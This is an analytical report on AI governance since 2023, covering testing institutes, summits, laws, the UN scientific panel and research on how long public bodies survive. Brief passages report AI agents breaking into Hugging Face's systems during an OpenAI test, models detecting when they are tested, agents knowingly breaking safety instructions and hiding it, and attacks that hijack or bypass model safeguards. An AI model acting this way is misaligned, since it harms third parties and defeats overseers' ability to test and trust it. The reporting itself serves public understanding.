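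On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the technique behind these models, and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, unlike the biologists of 1974, who kept to their own pause. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

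On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier to sign.

Governments responded in the second half of the year. In July seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release and protect them from theft. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration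 there that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm.

American concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then held steady. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, then barely moved, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Downs's cycle predicts a decline in attention, but Pew measures how people feel once a pollster has raised the subject, so Americans could have stayed worried about AI even if they had stopped thinking about it.

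Official interest varied more. It cooled in 2025, when the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and revived in 2026 after new models and a serious security breach. The revival was partly a second alarm, and some of what governments did that year had little to do with the alarm of 2023.

### What governments and companies created

| Body or rule | Created | Changed or ended | Standing in December 2026 |
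|---|---|---|---|
| British testing institute | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute became AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Operating; cannot block a release |
| American testing institute | Announced November 2023 | AI Safety Institute became Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Operating; cannot block a release |
| Network of testing institutes | November 2024 | Took a new name without "safety", December 2025 | Operating |
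| Summit series | November 2023 | Later hosts widened the agenda | Continuing; declarations are voluntary |
| Company promises to the White House | July 2023 | Never formally withdrawn | Voluntary |
| Company promises in Seoul | May 2024 | | Voluntary |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it, January 2025 | Ended |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | August 2023 | | Law |
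| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021; in force August 2024 | Gained rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT | Law |
| Californian law on frontier AI | September 2025 | | Law since January 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | Second edition, February 2026 | Continuing; advisory |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | First members appointed February 2026 | Operating; advisory |
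| Federal bills on frontier AI | 2026 | | Only proposed |

### Testing institutes without a veto

Britain built its AI safety institute out of a task force that had started with £100 million. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India also had institutes by late 2025. Rachovitsa considers the British institute the only one in the group with enough resources.

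The institutes depend on the companies' cooperation. Companies give institute staff access to models, often before release, and the staff test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. If they found that a new model gave good advice on growing a dangerous virus, they could warn the company and their own ministers, but they could not block its release by issuing an order or withholding a licence.

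The new names reflected a narrower mandate. Rachovitsa writes that both institutes now deal only with security, meaning threats from malicious people, and have dropped subjects such as bias and discrimination. That overstates the change in Britain, whose institute announced a fund of about £15 million in July 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The description is more accurate for the American institute. The United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, and it joined Britain in asking the other members to rename the network, which they at first refused to do.

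Both institutes still exist and test models, and there is a little evidence that their testing has made the models safer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The company fixed the flaw within one working day. But it had strong reasons to fix such a flaw, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if an institute's finding threatened a profitable release.

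The US government did take a frontier model off the market in June 2026, but not through the institute. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Kurdish news network Rudaw reports that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help users find software weaknesses, though Anthropic disputed this. The company switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

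Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the suspension lasted 18 days. They call such interventions reckless because officials imposed and reversed this one at their own discretion, under export controls and without any procedure set out in law. Officials may have been right to act, but the bodies that governments created in 2023 to deal with frontier models played no part in the strongest action taken against one in these three years.

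### Summits and company promises

After Bletchley, governments met in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement in Paris. The series barely qualifies as an institution, because it has no staff or budget of its own and each host chooses the theme. Its main achievement is the work it started, including the British institute and the International AI Safety Report.

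In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would withhold a model. About a dozen companies have since published such policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their thresholds. But the developers choose those thresholds themselves, and no outsider checks them against a common standard.

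The companies' promises to the White House have a mixed record. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. This low figure may partly reflect secrecy, since a company might protect its models well without disclosing how, but it still means the public cannot tell whether most of these companies kept their word.

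American nuclear utilities also inspected themselves after Three Mile Island, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded them and a regulator could close their plants. AI companies have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, but it does not grade its members.

### Laws with different origins

The alarm of 2023 changed the EU AI Act but did not cause it, since the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The original proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Negotiators added a chapter on those models before reaching agreement in December 2023. Companies that develop the most capable ones must now assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to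 3% of their worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. By the end of 2026 it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them.

China responded directly to ChatGPT with rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 after a first draft in April. They require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, the closest thing to a licence in any large country. Much of the assessment concerns political content, though, so it protects less against the dangers that worried Bengio than its strictness suggests.

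California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to release a model. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has produced a framework convention on AI, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

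At the end of 2026, the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. These bills go well beyond anything Washington considered in 2023, and the lawmakers who wrote them were also responding to capabilities that models had gained since then.

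The talks between the United States and China have also produced no binding obligations for either government. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

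### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment and chose Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The advisers could comment, but the experts had full control of the text. The British testing institute provides the secretariat.

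The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. Its readers have been the governments at the summits. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates its release to 3 February, shortly before the New Delhi meeting. The report does the job governments gave it, but it depends on Britain's willingness to host it and on an invitation from each summit. No treaty or resolution requires anyone to produce a third edition.

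### The United Nations panel

The UN's panel took longer to set up. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which recommended a permanent scientific panel the following year. Governments agreed to it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and then spent most of another year working out the details.

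The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted on 26 August, set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must produce a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any, and they can add shorter briefs whenever they see a need. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The mandates of both the panel and the Dialogue exclude military uses of AI.

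More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them. Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus, but when the General Assembly considered the names in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank.

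The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Another American official, quoted in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence. The panel has no authority over anybody, so this objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come later, since an agreed account of the risks could strengthen the case for a treaty. Two Americans still sit on the panel, as do two Chinese members.

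### How it differs from the climate panel

Governments belong to the IPCC and approve its summaries line by line. They appointed the AI panel's members, but neither governments nor the UN have a say over what those members write. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sets out the consequences in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, identifying three main differences between the two panels.

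The AI panel has to report every year, while the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. The AI panel's faster schedule gives outside experts less time to find mistakes, particularly in the briefs.

The AI panel also had to begin without rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide how it chooses authors, handles conflicts of interest and settles disagreements. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to work them out. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the panel's members to publish whatever procedures they adopted.

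The AI panel is also further from governments than the climate panel is. In the 1980s, it was mainly the United States that wanted governments inside the climate panel, partly to keep control of the scientists. With the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to give some administrative guidance and have more influence over nominations, but richer countries resisted any such role for governments. Oweke represented the side that lost this argument, which may be why he stresses the danger of a panel that governments ignore. The danger is real, though, because no government has approved anything the AI panel has written, so any government can easily dismiss its work.

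In this respect the panel is more like the six-member advisory group that preceded the IPCC. That group's members also spoke only for themselves, and they had little influence. The panel is better placed because the General Assembly appointed it and gave it an annual audience.

### The July report and the September brief

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They had about four months before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. After meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, they published a preliminary report on 1 July and left the first comprehensive report for 2027.

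The panel's central idea is an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they regulate AI, but by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. To show how fast AI is changing, the panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and that the length of software task leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Meanwhile, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

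The panel is frank about the limits of its knowledge. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but little evidence of whether any of them work. It could not say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what will happen to jobs, or how far AI has increased the danger of engineered pandemics. It also looked beyond the most advanced models to inequalities between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Some 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

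Some of this repeats the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites for the evidence dilemma. Bengio led the report and co-chairs the panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent findings.

The first brief followed on 21 September and dealt with a single incident. During a test at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the intrusion between May and July.

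In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio argued that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory for the first time: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The release also gives a more ordinary explanation, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's members worried more that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

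An IPCC-style procedure could not have produced an assessment within months of the event. The brief came out unedited in the week world leaders gathered in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

### Disputes over independence and framing

Critics have focused on the panel's funding and its members' personal interests. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests. Members must disclose their interests when they apply and keep the disclosures up to date, but the public cannot read them. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts'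 declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

There are grounds for asking. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea. Their remedy is easy to adopt, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse it.

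They also object to how the panel handled disagreement. The General Assembly asked for an account of what scientists agree and disagree about, but the July report offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Readers cannot tell which findings the 40 members disagreed about, or how. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to its main findings, and the AI panel could do the same without involving governments.

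Their complaint about evidence is weaker. They say the panel criticises companies for testing themselves and then relies on material from developers or people close to them. One of their examples, the estimate of how quickly task lengths double, comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. But METR depends on the companies for access, and some of these figures may have no fully independent source.

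The other dispute is about who or what the panel holds responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD's first version referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio fears that laws based on such a definition would overlook the companies. The wording matters because governments copy definitions, as the EU did from the OECD. But Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and the report also devotes several pages to the power of a few firms.

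Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar criticism of the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They think it treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. The two explanations are compatible. If a tiger escapes through a gate the zoo left open, the zoo is liable, but it still helps to know that the tiger had been testing the gate. The panel's emphasis would do harm if it led governments to wait for better training methods when they could already hold the company responsible.

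The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to present its first full report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel before then, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The UN must support the panel from existing resources, and any further support depends on donors.

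## How long public bodies last once attention has moved on

Britain's AI testing institute turned three in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will last. Political scientists have tracked hundreds of older public bodies, and their records give a rough idea of the odds. Those records can also be used to test Downs's claim that agencies founded at the height of public concern almost always outlive that concern.

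### What governments did after concern peaked

Peters and Hogwood compared 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 with public concern in 79 Gallup polls, by policy area and decade. In seven of the twelve areas the polls covered, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. It peaked before public concern only in welfare policy.

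If the peaks had fallen at random across five decades, only two or three of the twelve would have matched, so the link is probably real. It is weaker for entirely new organisations, where five areas matched and three peaked before public concern did. Much of the later activity rearranged existing organisations. Among commerce agencies, for example, successions rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

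Measuring by decade is too imprecise for alarms that last a year or two. A peak of concern in 1961 and an agency founded in 1969 count as simultaneous, while a peak in December 1969 and an agency opened a month later count as a decade apart. The figures also cannot show whether worried voters brought about an agency or the agency's publicity worried the voters.

Downs also expected a problem to receive more attention after its peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood report that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak in five areas: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport. But the first "decade" in their data covers less than seven years and the last covers twelve and a half, which probably inflates the later totals. Transport had 59 changes in the 27 years before its peak decade and 22 in the twelve and a half years after it, so its yearly rate fell. The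 rate also fell for housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five. The evidence for Downs's claim is stronger in defence and welfare, where the yearly rate roughly doubled.

### How often Washington closes an agency

An agency that survives five reorganisations adds five entries to a list of organisational changes, so the number of changes is a poor guide to whether agencies survive. Many scholars used to think that federal agencies rarely ceased to exist. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 had, but his method missed every agency founded after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

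In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used a cleaned-up list on which 227 of 398 agencies (57%) had ended. All three percentages are about six in ten.

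In most of these cases, the agency's work continued. Lewis did not count a change of name or department alone as a death, but he did count one that also changed the agency's functions, even if some of its staff and duties carried on. By that definition, the Interstate Commerce Commission died in 1995, although a new board took over its remaining responsibilities.

Political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies died. An agency was about 67% more likely to die in a given year if the president came from a different party from the president at its founding. The risk was highest when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the founding and the other party later controlled both. War more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganized the government to fight it. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to die as those the executive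 had set up alone. Supporters of a new body therefore have good reason to establish it by statute while the public is still worried.

### The most dangerous age

Researchers who study survival use the hazard rate, the chance that a body still open at the start of a year will close during that year. If a government founds 100 agencies and closes four in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 4%. If 80 are left at the start of the sixth year and the government closes eight of them that year, the rate has risen to 10%.

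In a 1967 book on bureaucracy, Downs predicted that an agency's risk of being abolished would fall with age because the agency would gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk rises at first and falls only later. Their estimates of when it peaks vary. The raw data show a peak at about five years, the fitted models place it between five and twelve, and the conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate.

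Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern by how politicians learn. Politicians mostly notice an agency through its scandals and failures, which are rare, so they take years to find out whether it is any good. Closing an agency is also expensive and hard to undo, so it makes sense to wait. Consistent with this, they found that agencies were less likely to be closed in years of large budget deficits, when one might expect politicians to look for things to cut. But they did not check whether closures followed scandals. A simpler explanation is that an agency's original supporters leave office after a few years. The pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out.

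Surviving ten years may not show that a body is durable, because the risk of closure could peak at five years or at twelve. On either estimate, the AI testing institutes still have their riskiest years ahead of them, although the American one, now renamed, has already survived a change of governing party.

### International organisations, living and otherwise

International bodies die less often than American agencies, but many still do. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had died by 2015, after an average of 23 years. Of these, 61 had successors, 40 merged with or disappeared into another organisation, 58 dissolved, and 48 faded away. Counting the successions and mergers as survival lowers the death rate to 21%.

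Eilstrup-Sangiovanni ran her statistical model twice, counting successions and mergers as survival in one version and not in the other. Security organisations were clearly at greater risk than economic ones only when successions and mergers counted as survival. A likely reason is that governments seldom replace a security organisation that has lost its purpose but often replace a technical one that needs reform. Scientific and technical organisations were safer than economic ones in both versions, which is mildly encouraging for bodies such as the IAEA, though its work is also about security.

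Gray classed about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies" that survive but achieve little. Counting only whether they still exist would give a survival rate of about 90%. Gray links the difference between living organisations and zombies to whether the secretariat can attract talented staff and act without constant permission from governments.

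The size of the secretariat seems to matter too. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations and found that those with more than 50 staff were much less likely to end without a successor. Only four of the large ones had done so, including the League of Nations. Size did not protect an organisation from being replaced. A large staff can lobby for new money and find new work, as the International Monetary Fund's did after the financial crisis of 2008. But governments may also give large staffs to the organisations they already mean to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open which explanation is right. The IPCC has survived with a small staff, though two larger UN agencies support it.

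### When a powerful member leaves

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, compared withdrawals with deaths across 532 organisations since 1909. On average, a member's departure did not make an organisation more likely to die, and neither did the departure of several members. The departure of a founding member did. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was actually more likely to survive.

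The last result sounds odd and rests on fragile statistics. The main model covers only one year ahead, and the extreme size of the estimate suggests that no organisation in the sample died within a year after a powerful member announced it was leaving. Over longer periods, only five of the 51 organisations that lost such a member died. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. All of them survived, and it later rejoined six. One that it did not rejoin, the UN Industrial Development Organization, lost a quarter of its budget in the mid-1990s. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay.

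Some organisations cannot do their job without a particular member. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore, collapsed after losing Australia, which mined 30% of the world's supply. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already declining. The Warsaw Pact's founders left because the Cold War was ending, which would have finished the alliance anyway.

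These findings are hard to apply to the American withdrawals of 2026. The two main results support opposite predictions for the climate convention, because the United States is both a powerful member and one of its founders. There is also no earlier case like an order to leave 66 bodies at once. An organisation that loses its largest funder usually turns to other rich members, who may be less generous when dozens of organisations ask them at the same time.

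### Counting the same bodies twice

The alarms before 2023 left behind or involved at least eleven bodies whose fate is known. If another body replaced or absorbed one of these, it appears as ended in the first count below and as surviving in the second.

| Body | What became of it | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
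| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Replaced by the Disarmament Commission, 1952 | Dead | Alive |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Divided between two new agencies under a 1974 law | Dead | Alive |
| IAEA | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
| NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Replaced by a committee with a broader remit, 2019 | Dead | Alive |
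| INPO | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
| Nuclear freeze campaign | Merged with SANE, 1987 | Dead | Alive |
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | Last met in 1990 | Dead | Dead |
| IPCC | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
| Climate convention's secretariat | Still operating | Alive | Alive |
| **Survivors** | | **6 of 11 (55%)** | **10 of 11 (91%)** |

The survival rate is therefore either middling or excellent, depending on how survival is counted. A third method counts bodies that lasted at least ten years before being replaced. This gives eight out of eleven, because it includes the US Atomic Energy Commission and the NIH committee, which were replaced only after many years.

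Neither of the two main ways of counting survivors suits every case. The first wrongly treats the end of the US Atomic Energy Commission as a failure, even though splitting the agency removed a conflict of interest. The second counts that commission as a survivor, but it also counts the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which never achieved the international control it was set up to arrange. It is more useful to ask whether a body's successor kept its task and the powers that went with it.

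### Why these rates are a rough guide

Few of the eleven bodies are of the kinds researchers have counted. Lewis left out advisory, research and multilateral bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies created by other international organisations, which excludes the IPCC and the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Neither included private organisations such as INPO. That leaves the US Atomic Energy Commission, the IAEA and perhaps the climate secretariat. Most of the new AI bodies are advisory or were set up by the UN, so the published rates apply poorly to them too.

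None of these researchers recorded whether the public was alarmed when a body began, so we cannot tell from their figures whether alarm makes a body last longer. It could shorten a body's life or lengthen it. Peters and Hogwood observe that governments that do a great deal in one area in a short time make mistakes and then have to reorganise. But alarm can also produce the votes for a statute, and agencies with a statute last longer.

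The choice of the eleven bodies also favours survivors, because historians remember organisations that survive to publish their own histories. Small committees that closed after a few years are easier to miss, as they were for Kaufman. A survival rate also leaves out every alarm that led to no new body. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter in 1983 left no official body behind, so their failure does not lower the rate.

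## Testing the explanations across the cases

Survival rates cover only the bodies that somebody founded. To see why some alarms left a working body behind and others did not, the comparison has to include the failures. The individual cases suggest seven conditions that might matter:

1. People had already seen the technology do harm.
2. A worked-out proposal, and an organisation to carry it out, were ready.
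3. The people, firms or states bound by the rules gained by staying in.
4. Compliance was cheap.
5. Others could check it.
6. The body gave advice instead of orders.
7. It had its own money or legal basis.

The table applies them to nine proposals and bodies. It omits the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose main job was to build weapons.

| Case | Harm seen | Plan and host ready | Members gained | Cheap | Checkable | Advice only | Own money or law | Outcome |
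|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership of atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | Late | No | No | Only with deep intrusion | No | No | Never founded |
| IAEA, 1957 | In 1945 | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for declared material | No | Yes | Lasted; works where states admit it |
| NIH rules on recombinant DNA, 1976 | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | The NIH's | Lasted; no known escapes |
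| INPO, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | On paper | Yes | Lasted; probably made plants safer |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | In 1945 | No | Disputed | In money | Partly | No | No | Never agreed |
| Cuts of 90% in warheads, after nuclear winter, 1983 | In 1945 | No | Disputed | In money | Partly | No | No | Never agreed |
| IPCC, 1988 | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to check | Yes | Weak | Lasted; reports regularly |
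| Climate convention, 1992 | Weakly | Yes | A little | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Lasted; emissions rose |
| Kyoto targets, 1997 | Weakly | Yes | Few did | Not for most | Yes | No | Yes | Lapsed after 2020 |

### Harm that people had already seen

Governments often seem to regulate only after people have died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, gives the example of American drug law. The United States began requiring companies to get approval before selling a new drug only after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. It began requiring proof that drugs worked only after thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies, mostly abroad.

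*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland calls such disasters focusing events because they suddenly draw public and official attention to the same problem. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a fourteen-year deadlock and passed a law on oil spills. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Birkland argues that this is because anyone could see the damage from the oil, while the effects of the reactor accident were intangible and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power.

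The oil law is also evidence that having a proposal ready helps, because Congress had been arguing over the subject since the mid-1970s. Three Mile Island looks more productive if one counts what the industry did as well as what politicians did. The utilities founded INPO, which did not require a new law.

Recombinant DNA is the clearest evidence that new rules don't require a disaster. Nobody had become ill from a spliced gene when biologists paused their experiments in 1974, and the NIH rules took effect two years later. This was possible because the biologists controlled the experiments and the NIH was willing to write rules. A disaster helps most in overcoming powerful opponents, and the rules had few of those in 1974.

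A disaster is not enough either. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was the most visible harm in any of these cases, but it did not persuade Stalin to accept foreign inspectors. In aviation, commercial interests and accidents both seem to have mattered. Industry leaders supported the American Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying would never become a big business until the government made it safer. But crashes were already common by then, and standards became much stricter after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

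### Waiting for a crisis, and drafting before it

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding international rules on AI may have to wait for a crisis. Their report for Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a deadlock between the two leading powers. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders examine its companies' models. Better-designed summits cannot change either position, but a shock might. They looked at three earlier ones:

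- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and officials understood how it spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital.
- WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no international body had responsibility for the problem.
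- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts and left little durable international machinery. Governments argued over where it came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not make anybody comply.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, the public trusts the relevant experts, and suitable organisations already exist. An AI disaster might easily fail to meet the first two conditions. If an AI system built in one country damaged another, the two governments would probably argue about who was to blame, as governments did over COVID-19.

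The three cases can't show that a crisis is necessary, because all of them were crises. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their varied responses and did not include a case like recombinant DNA, where people acted before a crisis. Their argument is more convincing for agreements between rival states, where consent is hardest to get. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments negotiated conventions on nuclear accidents at the IAEA and adopted them within five months.

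Wilkinson and colleagues mainly advise drafting agreements now. Diplomats would settle a text's purpose, its main obligations and the limits that would trigger set procedures, and leave some parts to be swapped in according to the kind of crisis. Governments could work on such a draft without committing themselves to it. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that trap heat, to the ozone treaty. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough countries were willing to accept it.

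No disaster preceded the Kigali Amendment, so it supports keeping a draft ready more than it supports expecting a crisis. A ready text also favors whoever wrote it, as the May–Johnson bill favored the War Department in 1945. Drafting in advance would be safer if people outside the agencies and companies with the most at stake took part.

### A proposal and an organisation to carry it out

Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts that a new body will appear where a plan already exists. The NIH committee met the day after the Asilomar conference, and the main governments had accepted the idea of a climate panel before the hot summer of 1988. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter had no plan that any official could adopt, and no new body followed.

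INPO doesn't fit this explanation, because the utilities designed it after the accident and needed only their own consent. Kyoto doesn't fit either, because its targets lapsed even though its negotiators had a convention, a secretariat and a successful model in the ozone treaty. The Baruch Plan came late, but it was the most detailed proposal in any of these cases, and a UN commission already existed to discuss it.

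A ready plan therefore saves time when the people who must agree are willing or nearly willing. It cannot make them willing.

### What members gained by staying in

In most of the cases that lasted, the people bound by the rules were better off accepting them than refusing. Biologists who complied kept their grants. Countries without nuclear weapons got help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons either, and governments in the IPCC got a say over its summaries. Stalin would have given up far more than he gained under the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the US Senate thought the same would be true for the United States under the Kyoto Protocol.

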